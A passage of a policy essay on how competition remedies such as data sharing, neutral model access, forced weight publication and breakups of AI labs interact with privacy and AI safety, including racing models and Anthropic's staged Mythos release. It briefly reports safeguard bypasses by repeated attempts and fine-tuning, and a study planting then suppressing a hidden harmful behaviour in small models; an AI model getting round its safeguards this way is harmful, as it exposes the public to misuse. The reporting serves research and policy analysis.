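The claim that fewer developers are easier to monitor assumes that someone is monitoring them. Without an inspector, three companies may be no safer than ten. Even an official inspector may look at only part of the problem. Gan notes that the accord on superintelligence announced by the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not restrict how fast labs may go. Defenders of the argument can answer that a small industry makes proper supervision affordable. But a small industry also has more money and influence to resist supervision, and a competition authority that rejects a breakup for this reason usually has no power to create the safety regulator it is counting on.

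## The view that conditions on access can reconcile the aims

Publishing a search log on the open web is far more dangerous than giving it to an audited company that may use it only to improve its search engine. Some economists, lawyers and security specialists therefore think that most of the conflict comes from a remedy's terms, and that an authority can usually keep the remedy if it writes the terms well.

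Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, applies this reasoning to Apple's objection that opening its phones would harm privacy and security. The argument is that users want an assistant that can read their email and check their bank balance, and that an authority can set standards for the companies that provide one. Scott Morton thinks these points, together with Apple's deal to use Google's Gemini model, demolish the privacy argument. That goes too far, because an attacker could exploit the access a user gives an assistant, and the friends who wrote to her have not agreed to let it read their messages. But good standards would reduce both risks.

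Some critics of the DMA want a similar design. Năsulea and Năsulea propose three tiers of access to Google's platform. Any registered developer could use Android's ordinary interfaces. A company that wanted access to the microphone or screen would need an independently audited security certificate, and one that wanted search data would have to assess the risk of re-identification and accept limits on how it used and stored the data. The idea comes partly from EU payment law, which sets stricter authentication and audit requirements for more sensitive bank data.

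Competition authorities also lean towards this view. In their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, the EU, UK and US authorities said they would closely scrutinise any claim that interoperability requires sacrificing privacy and security.

### How conditional access works

Conditional access is limited to vetted recipients and stated uses, is subject to audit, and can be withdrawn. The fullest examples so far are the European Commission's July decision on search data and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the Google search case. Each condition addresses a particular harm, and most also make the remedy less useful to rivals.

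Eligibility rules keep out data brokers, spies and others who want the asset for purposes other than competing. They may also keep out small entrants, and a lot depends on who applies them. In the United States, the plaintiffs decide who qualifies, with advice from a Technical Committee of five experts. In Europe, Google reviews applications against set criteria. While the measures were still in draft, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Europe’s Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* warned that every decision left to Google could cause delay.

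Before sharing data, the owner alters or withholds the most sensitive material. This protects the people in the records, but rivals may lose the rare queries they most need. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wanted the Commission to state goals for both privacy and usefulness, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the filters remove too much or too little. The draft referred only to a "residual" risk of re-identification, and the Commission's new term for the remaining risk, "insignificant", is no easier to measure.

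Limits on use stop a recipient from repurposing the asset. The Commission forbids recipients to use Google's data for advertising, profiling or training general-purpose AI models. The US licence looks looser for AI companies, since it lets them use the data to serve people through a chatbot. Strict limits make it harder for young companies to change their products, which they often need to do.

A separated environment keeps shared data away from the recipient's other files. This prevents a company from matching searches against its customer accounts, which might reveal who typed them but might also help the company improve its service. The equivalent for a model is access through the developer's servers, where the developer can see its competitors' business as well as any misuse. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, would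 forbid providers to use information about competitors to build copycat products.

Auditors check for weak security and forbidden uses. Recipients of Google's European data must pass an audit before they get the data, another within six months and then one every year. Each audit takes money and staff time that a small search engine could have spent on its product.

The power to withdraw access gives recipients a reason to follow the rules. Nobody can recall published weights, so conditional access cannot make open release safe. The threat of withdrawal can also deter investors, particularly if a competitor holds that power. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Ramzanali and Wheeler write that an Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to keep selling Claude to Windsurf, which is a commercial reason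 rather than a safety one.

Periodic reviews deal with new methods of attack and new AI abilities. The Commission will review its search-data measures every two years, and can reopen them sooner if the facts change materially. Năsulea and Năsulea want significant advances in AI to trigger a review automatically, because an agent that makes payments on its own may later use a permission written for a voice assistant. But if reviews are frequent, a company that builds a product on a permission can't be sure the permission will last.

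Finally, a public-security exception lets an authority exclude a company that meets all the ordinary criteria. Google can ask the Commission to exempt it from sharing data with a particular company, or the Commission can act on its own initiative. The exception covers threats that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But officials may be unable to discuss the evidence in public, so the exception could become a way to keep out a strong foreign rival.

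### Strict vetting and small entrants

In SC Media's *In Europe, security has become the price of entry*, Steve Durbin, head of the Information Security Forum, an association of large companies, says that security is now part of what qualifies a company to compete. This favors companies that already have a security department.

Conditions on access can be expensive to meet, as they were in Australia. Its Consumer Data Right required the four largest banks to share customers' data from 2020, but only with accredited companies. At the launch, the government said 39 providers were working on accreditation. Nearly a year later, nine had it and three were actively receiving data, according to InnovationAus. One applicant had spent more than $100,000, and its chief executive said small financial technology firms could neither afford the process nor meet its security requirements. Cornwalls' *The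 “Consumer Data Right (CDR) as a service” for Australian Fintechs* gives an estimate of up to A$250,000 for a completed application. iTnews' *Govt lowers barriers to consumer data right participation* reports that only 18 businesses had accreditation when the government added easier routes, including sponsorship.

These figures don't show how many of the missing companies would have handled the data badly, but the government evidently thought the rules were keeping out too many good ones. The European Commission may face the same problem, because a search company less than two years old can get Google's data only if it has raised more than €50 million.

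Vetting can also let an authority safely admit more rivals. Suppose each unaudited recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the data each year, and audits cut this to 0.25%. Twenty audited recipients then carry about the same total risk as five unaudited ones, roughly 5%. However, if the audits are so expensive that only three companies apply, competition gains little even though the data are safer.

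The parties to the US search case argued over this trade-off. Courthouse News reported that the Justice Department's lawyer urged Judge Mehta not to put too many limits on who could qualify. Google wanted every Qualified Competitor to reapply each year, since a company might drop its plan to compete once it had the data. The plaintiffs called this "unnecessary red tape" and preferred audits of companies that aroused suspicion.

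Mehta sided with Google. He explained in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the harm may already have happened by the time anyone has a reason to start an audit. He expected no difficulty for Microsoft, DuckDuckGo or OpenAI, and not much for newcomers. His point about audits is sound, but the Australian figures are a reason to doubt his prediction about newcomers. Under the US design, the Technical Committee carries out the audits and Google pays the Committee's expenses, so a small company should at least avoid the auditor's bill.

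### One safety standard for every firm

Access conditions do little to address the concern that companies will test less if they have more rivals. In the Brookings commentary *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Levin (2024) propose an enforceable safety standard for all AI companies. If the law requires every company to adopt a safeguard, none can undercut the others by leaving it out.

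Wheeler and Levin think a voluntary code would fail because it is only as good as its weakest member and nobody can enforce it. They propose that companies and civil society groups write the standard under government supervision, with auditors to check compliance and penalties for violators. They cite two American precedents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority applies an industry-written code under the securities regulator's supervision, and an industry-led electricity body, overseen by the federal energy regulator, sets policies to prevent blackouts.

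Antimonopoly writers have reason to worry about this arrangement, because companies that help write a standard can tilt it in their favour. Even a fair standard may burden small firms more. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with ten million customers pays 50 cents per customer, while one with 10,000 pays $500. Lawmakers can reduce this disparity by tying the most expensive duties to a model's capabilities, so that a small company with a harmless product is exempt. A national standard also does not cover foreign developers whose models people can download.

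Competitors who write a standard together need to know that antitrust law allows it. Wheeler and Levin cite a 2014 statement in which US authorities said sharing technical information about cyberthreats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because it differs greatly from sharing prices or business plans. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has asked for clearer guidance on safety testing and privacy technology. Such guidance would be much narrower than the exemption AI companies have sought for a joint slowdown. Wheeler and Levin say that safety cooperation must not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition, and a joint slowdown would probably affect all three.

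### Remedies that carry less hazard

An authority can also choose a remedy, such as a limit on contracts, that needs few safety conditions because it does not require the company to share anything. The US District Court for the District of Columbia limited Google's default-placement contracts to one year. It also barred Google from withholding its app store from phone makers that decline to install Gemini, and from paying phone makers to refuse a rival's AI product.

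The National Taxpayers Union's *Google antitrust ruling* welcomes the narrower package because an order to share the whole search index could have created privacy and national-security risks. In a separate case over Google's advertising technology, the judge also refused a breakup and ordered Google to change its conduct, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*.

However, safer remedies may be too weak. Mehta thought the contract rules were a good start but would not open the market by themselves, so he also ordered data sharing. A company that is free to make deals with phone makers still needs a search engine good enough for them to want.

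Ramzanali and Wheeler would ban AI model providers from unjustly discriminating in price, speed or quality of service. This would stop a provider from cutting off a customer merely for competing with it, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, but would not require it to publish its weights. Because the ban covers only "unjust" discrimination, it should, like common carriage, let providers refuse dangerous customers. Regulators would then have to determine whether a refusal was really made for safety or for commercial reasons, which is much harder when no cofounder has openly given a commercial reason.

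Narechania and Sitaraman would add public options, which are government-run services that compete with private ones. A public computing centre could give universities and startups an alternative without forcing any company to open its systems, and it could vet its own users. It would also cost taxpayers money and give thieves another target. Because it would leave a dominant firm's exclusionary contracts in place, it works better alongside competition law than as a replacement for it.

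### Safety review before a remedy takes effect

The US judgment requires the plaintiffs and the Technical Committee to choose privacy and security safeguards before Google shares any user data. Google then has up to six months to put the safeguards in place, and the plaintiffs decide whether they work. Năsulea and Năsulea want the Commission to publish the advice it receives from cybersecurity agencies before it adopts a decision, so that outsiders can see whether anyone examined the risks.

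In *Designing the Technical Committee*, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend that the US committee test Google's compliance systems before adopting them. Their model is the committee that oversaw Microsoft's antitrust remedy two decades ago, which had an office at the company, interviewed employees and read source code. The same access would help the new committee check a claim that some form of sharing is unsafe. Two of the contributors work for DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which have a commercial interest in the remedy.

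Reviews take time, and Google benefits from delay. The judgment lasts six years, so a year-long review would use up a sixth of it unless the court granted an extension. Arnao and colleagues would presume that any dispute lasting more than 30 days is a problem, and would take it to the court if Google caused the delay. Preparation can continue during the appeals. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, Google and the Justice Department asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026.

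### Where the three views disagree

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to strangers a more open market can justify. Much of it, though, turns on questions that evidence could help to answer:

- Does a right to use an AI model give dangerous people capabilities they could not get elsewhere?
- Do additional frontier developers make the others test less, or are the existing companies already racing as fast as they can?
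- Do providers of computing power check their customers less carefully when those customers can easily go elsewhere?
- Can engineers hide the people in search and chatbot records and still leave rivals something useful?
- When Facebook opened its interface to outside developers and later closed it, how much did each decision affect privacy and competition?
- Can courts tell a real safety or security reason from a pretext?
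- Have phones become less secure where the law has forced their makers to open them?
- When a dominant firm makes a privacy change that hurts its rivals, how much privacy do users gain?
- Can competition, privacy and safety regulators agree on conditions soon enough for a remedy to work?

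## Does mandated access to AI models spread dangerous capabilities?

An authority could order an AI developer to sell use of its model to all customers, give the weights to selected rivals, or publish the weights. These orders carry very different risks, because most of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers and no longer apply when others run the model themselves.

### Which safeguards survive

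If a mandate only requires a developer to sell access to its model, customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's over the internet, without receiving the model's weights. The developer loses only the right to refuse customers without a good reason. It can still check who they are, block dangerous requests with filters, keep logs and close accounts.

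That freedom has some safety value, because filters don't stop every attack. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. But a provider that keeps logs may notice the failed attempts and close the account before one works.

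Fine-tuning, in which customers train the provider's model further on their own examples, needs to be treated separately from ordinary use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of closed models as well as open ones. A provider required to sell ordinary use to everyone could still test fine-tuned versions before running them, or choose not to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models.

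A developer that has to share weights with selected rivals can vet them and bind them by contract. But each rival then runs its own copy, so it can switch off the filters, and the developer can't see the logs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points to Meta's first LLaMA model as a warning. Meta limited that model to approved users in 2023, but the weights soon circulated publicly.

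Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can often reverse this training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again. Developers could test how well their safeguards resist tampering, but they seldom report such tests, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

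| Safeguard | Selling use through an API | Sharing weights with selected rivals | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | On every customer | On the rivals, but not on their customers | None |
| Filters | Developer controls them | Each rival can remove them | Any user can remove them |
| Logs | Developer holds them | Each rival holds its own | Developer has none |
| Withdrawal | Developer can close an account | Works only if the rival deletes every copy | Impossible |

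### Distillation

A customer can copy some of a model's ability without seeing its weights. The customer sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models.

Distillation can be cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), so a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $40,000, plus a smaller sum for the questions. The customer also has to pay for training, and a distilled copy is usually less capable than the original.

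So even a duty to sell access can pass on capability, because a customer can train another model on the answers and run it without the original's filters or logs. The danger depends partly on what those filters blocked. If the provider refuses questions about weapons, the customer can't use its answers to teach the new model about them. General programming skill, which is useful for finding security flaws, is harder to withhold because the questions that teach it look like ordinary work.

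Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all restrict how customers can use their services to develop competing models, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). These terms reduce the spread of capability, but they also protect the companies' sales and apply equally to rivals whose models would be harmless. Gomes lists watermarks and fingerprints that could help show that one model learned from another. This evidence might help a provider win a lawsuit, but it would not remove the copied model.

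### Neutral access

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a blueprint from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, contains a draft US statute to enact the ban on unjust discrimination that Ramzanali and Wheeler favour. The ban would cover price, quality of service and which versions of a model each customer can get. Providers could not favour companies they had invested in or charge customers for switching, and they would have to publish their policies on refusing service. Congress could pass the draft as a law, the Federal Trade Commission could try to adopt it as a rule, or a court could impose it as an antitrust remedy.

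Under the blueprint, providers could refuse access to foreign adversaries and organisations on sanctions lists. It is also meant to let them act against fraud and security risks, but the sample wording lists protecting against malicious activity among the things the law does not *require* providers to do. Read literally, this excuses providers from preventing misuse rather than permitting them to prevent it. A legislature could easily correct the wording.

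It is harder to draft rules for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If a provider bans every customer from doing this, the ban would probably comply with a rule that customers be treated alike. But Ramzanali and Rajan want providers to treat customers as they treat themselves, and a rival could object that the provider's own engineers are free to train models on its answers.

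The Brookings commentary supports the neutrality rule because Anthropic has cut off competitors more than once. Anthropic withdrew Claude from the coding company Windsurf, and in August 2025 it cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through another company's coding tool, Cursor, while developing its own model. The commentary argues that current US antitrust law is unlikely to help, since it generally lets even a monopolist choose its customers. But it concedes that a company in Windsurf's position can usually switch to an equally good model.

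These cases call for different answers. Windsurf sold a coding tool, so cutting it off did little for safety. OpenAI and xAI build frontier models and could have learned from Claude's answers. Even for them, the safety argument for cutting off access is mixed, because OpenAI was comparing the models' safety as well as their coding and writing, and outside safety checks are useful.

### Small public models

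Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a limited form of compulsory open release. One to three months after deploying a frontier model, a lab would have to publish a small "analog" of it, distilled from the original and trained on the same data, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. Outside researchers could look for flaws in the analog and test repairs, which the lab would then apply to the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

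The plan works only if repairs carry over from small models to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a change to the model's internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. They adapted the change to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where the behaviour fell from nearly 100% of trials to under 5%. The largest model was six times the size of the smallest, but under the proposed limits a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that large models may behave in ways that small ones don't.

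Their case for safety also partly conflicts with their case for usefulness. They argue that analogs would be too weak for serious misuse, but they also say that compression can shrink a very large model with a capability loss of less than 2%. If that held for dangerous skills, a small public copy would spread them. The plan would achieve little as a competition remedy, because it deliberately gives rivals a model that customers would not buy instead of the original.

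### What authorities have ordered so far

No competition authority appears to have imposed any of these duties by early December 2026. The European Commission's order to Meta about WhatsApp gives rival assistants access to Meta's users, not to its models, so it passes on no AI capability. Schrepel (2026) notes in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that the Commission had never before set a price of zero in an abuse-of-dominance order.

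Governments have more often considered restricting access to models than requiring it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer and decided against it. In June the US Commerce Department required licences before foreign nationals could use Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic responded by temporarily switching off its public model, Fable, for all users. A competition authority that ordered access to such a model would have to ensure that its order complied with export controls.

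### Measuring the added danger

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the marginal risk of open models. An analyst first identifies the threat and who might carry it out, then assesses how much risk and protection exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked left out or only partly completed some of these steps.

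Their own results differed greatly between threats. They judged that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. But they judged that open image models had added a lot to the danger of fake sexual images, because people could adapt a model to depict a particular victim.

The reassuring judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that models would not greatly change the balance between them. Those assumptions look weaker now. In 2026 AISI tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack required 32 steps that would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model, GLM-5.2, got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. A long run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46,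 compared with $85 for the closed model. These results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-defended company, because no defenders were watching the simulated network.

A marginal-risk analysis can also miss gradual change. If each new open model adds only a little risk compared with the previous one, every release looks acceptable, even though ten releases together may add a lot. Analysts should therefore compare each model with what was available on a fixed earlier date, as well as with its predecessor.

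It is still unclear how much safeguards on open models help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest full edition, describes new methods for making models resist tampering. OpenAI, for example, deliberately retrained its gpt-oss open models for harmful uses and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. But the report also cites research in which people disabled safeguards by retraining models, and it describes the new methods' value against real attackers as uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests judging each model separately, because some could enable acute misuse if published and others could concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed.

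### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how much sooner criminals would get a model's abilities if an authority forced the developer to publish the model.

The 2026 safety report, published in February, put this lag at about a year. More recent estimates are shorter. Mozilla's September report gives about four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind. The estimates use different tests, which explains part of the change since February.

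Cyber ability seems to spread a little more slowly. In July, AISI estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, is consistent with the upper end of AISI's July estimate.

These figures weaken the case against publishing older models. An order to publish a year-old model would probably add little danger, but it would not help rivals much either. An order to publish the newest model could bring its abilities forward by a few months, and might also shorten the next lag because open developers would build on it. The figures compare only models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

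### The novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Among 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a written exam, because a model may explain a procedure correctly to someone who still can't carry it out.

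The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If it had two equal groups and a 10% completion rate among people without AI, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 27%, but only about a 15% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Even the smaller rise would matter for a danger such as an engineered epidemic.

The models in the trial also date from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable. The results for novices don't show how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill. The trial is a good reason to doubt that publishing a model of that generation would have let amateurs make weapons, but it is much weaker evidence about a model released in late 2026.

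### Where refused users go

Gomes argues that restricting access can make AI use harder to supervise. People who can't get a model openly may use unapproved tools, foreign providers or open models on their own computers, where nobody monitors them. Gomes accepts that governed alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, would keep more of them under supervision.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, which shows that buyers evade hardware controls. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither finding shows what people do after a provider refuses them a model. The Brookings commentary is more relevant because it describes Chinese open models as a way around any attempt by US companies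 to block competing developers.

Displacement, where a customer who is refused access moves to an open model, matters most for safety when that customer is dangerous. If an honest startup moves, the provider can no longer see some harmless programming. A criminal who moves avoids the provider's logs but has to use a model that is some months behind. The argument therefore supports a duty to sell filtered access, which keeps honest customers in supervised channels, but not publishing the strongest models, which would give the criminal the better model without supervision.

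### Could a duty to deal have reached Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations. The first partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that the aim was to let software makers test the model against their own products before attackers had anything similar. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

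Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by early June more than 200 companies and governments had access, and that others had spent two months lobbying for it. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version for the general public. Its filters sent risky questions about cybersecurity and biology, and some legitimate security work, to a weaker model. The current Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model with different safeguards, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

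The danger of a duty to deal therefore depends on which model it covers. Anthropic already sells Fable to the public, so requiring it to sell Fable to competitors too would add little danger beyond distillation. Requiring it to sell Mythos to everyone, however, would mean a public release without the filters that made one acceptable.

Existing US law would probably not have required either, since firms have no general antitrust duty to trade with others, according to The Monopoly Problem's *The Antitrust Law of Refusal to Deal* (2026). The Vanderbilt draft might have, though not while Anthropic withheld Mythos from every customer, because it would have been treating them all the same. But once Anthropic offered the model to CrowdStrike, a competing security company could have complained under the draft's rule on version availability.

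Under the draft, the outcome would depend on whether the two companies were "similarly situated". Anthropic could reasonably put the makers of widely used operating systems first, because fixing flaws in those systems protects many people. It would have more difficulty explaining why it gave the model to one security company but not to an equally trustworthy competitor. Amazon and Microsoft were both among the early partners and have invested in Anthropic, which would raise questions under the draft's ban on favouring affiliates. Their inclusion doesn't prove favouritism, since any sensible list of important software makers would include both.

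A badly designed access duty could make releases less safe. If a developer could be sued for giving some defenders access before others, it might withhold a dangerous model from everyone, and hospitals and software makers would lose their head start. A better law would allow staged release if the developer published its criteria, applied them to investors and competitors alike, and let an outside body review refusals. Anthropic's verification programmes are closer to this than its original list of partners was, though Anthropic still decides who gets access. Axios notes that selective access also helps labs make money from their most powerful models.

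The head start was probably short. If open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned that the earlier pattern might not hold, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A larger version of the novice trial, using current models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, could compare people given only web access, the best open model, a filtered closed model, or the same closed model without filters. If people with the filtered model did no better than those with the best open model, a duty to sell filtered access would add little danger. If people with the unfiltered model did much better, that would be a strong reason not to order its publication.

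For cyberattacks, AISI could run each new open model through the tests used on Mythos Preview in April and record when one first matches its results. Distillation needs a separate experiment. An independent team could buy ordinary access to a closed model under the provider's usual monitoring, train its own model on the outputs, and measure how much of a harmless test skill that model learned before the provider noticed.

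Investigators of real attacks could also record which models the attackers used and whether a provider had previously refused them. If attackers mostly use open models already, restrictions on closed ones prevent less harm than their supporters hope. If they mostly use closed models despite the monitoring, a duty to serve every customer is riskier than it looks. The harm to competition also needs measuring. Axios suggests watching whether companies with restricted access find flaws and build products that other companies can't match.

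## Do more frontier developers make a more dangerous race?

Breaking up a technology company adds a competitor to the AI race only if the part split off can build frontier models. If a court made Google sell its Chrome browser, Google would still have the same AI researchers and computers. Forcing Google to sell DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, would create a new independent developer, and Google would probably build a replacement laboratory.

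### What separating DeepMind would change

Google can pay for DeepMind's research from its advertising income. DeepMind can justify that funding by improving search, advertising and phone software, so it has less need to rush risky products to market. An independent DeepMind would need customers or investors quickly, and might turn to military or business clients that Google has been slower to pursue. Monopolies are often slow to exploit their own research. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI released ChatGPT.

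A split would also make it harder for developers to agree to slow down. Google had two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, until it merged them in 2023. Undoing that merger would add a party to any such agreement, and executives who had just lost an expensive antitrust case would be wary of meeting competitors. Security would also be harder, because researchers who know Google's methods would work at both companies and thieves would have a second set of model weights to try to steal.

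On the other hand, an independent DeepMind would lose Google's money, data and computing power, so it might build powerful models more slowly. Its managers might take AI risk more seriously than Google's do, and might find it easier to reach an agreement with OpenAI than Google would with Microsoft. But DeepMind might not be short of money for long. OpenAI and Anthropic raised billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and DeepMind's record means it could probably find a rich partner too.

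A breakup could therefore slow AI development at first and speed it up later. An authority that ordered a breakup to get the slowdown would be weakening a competitor on purpose, which is an odd use of a law meant to give customers better products at lower prices.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the effect of extra competitors on a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

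Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. If one team adds a little safety, δ, this helps only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected gain is δ/*n*. But the extra caution also lowers its chance of winning by about δ/μ. Each victory lost this way replaces an outcome worth *s* with one worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the expected loss is δ*es*/μ. The gain and the loss balance when

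*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, because each is less likely to win and so less likely to benefit from its own caution.

If each team knows only its own capability, the same reasoning gives *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)). A weak team now knows it can win only by taking fewer precautions, and stronger teams cut some of their own in response.

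If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's capability advantage over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. It prefers this to losing if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader can deter it by keeping *s* no higher than Δ/*e*.

These formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5:

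| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column of the table. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know the least about capabilities. Once teams know their own capabilities, revealing everyone else's can raise or lower the risk. It lowers the risk in the table, where μ is 1, but if μ is 2, it raises the risk for two teams from 19% to 23%.

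But extra teams don't always add danger. If *e* is only 0.05, μ is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 37% with two teams and 31% with five. The best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions and still win. In the public case, the risk rises with *n* only because a larger field usually has a closer contest at the top. A newcomer far behind the leaders adds no risk, because it leaves Δ unchanged.

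The results depend heavily on the assumption that one team wins everything. Real developers overtake each other every few months, and several sell their products at once, so the company in second place still earns money. The assumption would be more realistic if a self-improving AI gave its developer a lead that nobody could close. The model also has no regulator, and its precautions always slow a team down, although some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The percentages show which way the risk moves, but they aren't forecasts.

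### Why companies may deploy too early

Much of the worry about racing is that companies don't pay for the harm they cause to third parties. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can lead companies to deploy earlier than is best for society even without this problem. They compare competing companies with companies that choose launch dates to maximise their joint profit, and find that competitors can deploy too early even where companies maximising joint profit would have the same incentives as society.

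Suppose two companies would split $100 million in sales equally if both finished testing before launch. If only one launches early, it takes 80% of those sales. Each early launch causes $20 million of expected accident damage, and the company responsible pays all of it.

A company whose rival waits earns $60 million by launching early ($80 million minus $20 million) and $50 million by waiting. If the rival launches early, the company earns $30 million by also launching early and $20 million by waiting. Both companies therefore launch early and earn $30 million each. A single owner of both companies would have waited, because early launches add accidents without adding to total sales.

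Liability doesn't solve the problem here, since each company already pays for its accidents but still launches early to take customers from its rival. Larger penalties could work, as could a rule requiring both companies to finish testing.

The result depends on how large the advantage of going first is. If the early company took only 60% of sales, it would earn $40 million and would do better to wait, provided its rival also waited. Choi and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which companies delay because they would rather learn from a rival's experiment than take the risk themselves. Customers may then get a useful product too late.

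Companies are more likely to race to launch when their technologies are similar. One plausible reason is that a company gains less from waiting if its model shares its rival's flaws, because an accident with either model would damage trust in both. Breaking up a laboratory could therefore make racing more likely, since the two halves would start with the same methods and perhaps the same models.

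### The sales that the US government requested

The closest real example comes from the Google search case. In November 2024 the plaintiffs asked the court to make Google sell Chrome and its stakes in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. In March 2025 they dropped the demand that Google sell its AI stakes and asked instead for advance notice of future investments, because evidence from AI companies had persuaded them that a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing market. Anthropic had told the court that a hurried sale would reduce the company's value and make it harder to raise money.

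Selling the stakes could have made two existing frontier developers more hostile to each other, though it would not have added a new one. Google profits if Anthropic succeeds, so the stake lowers Google's hostility, which is *e* in the racing model. Competition authorities dislike such stakes for much the same reason, because a company that owns part of a rival has less to gain from beating it.

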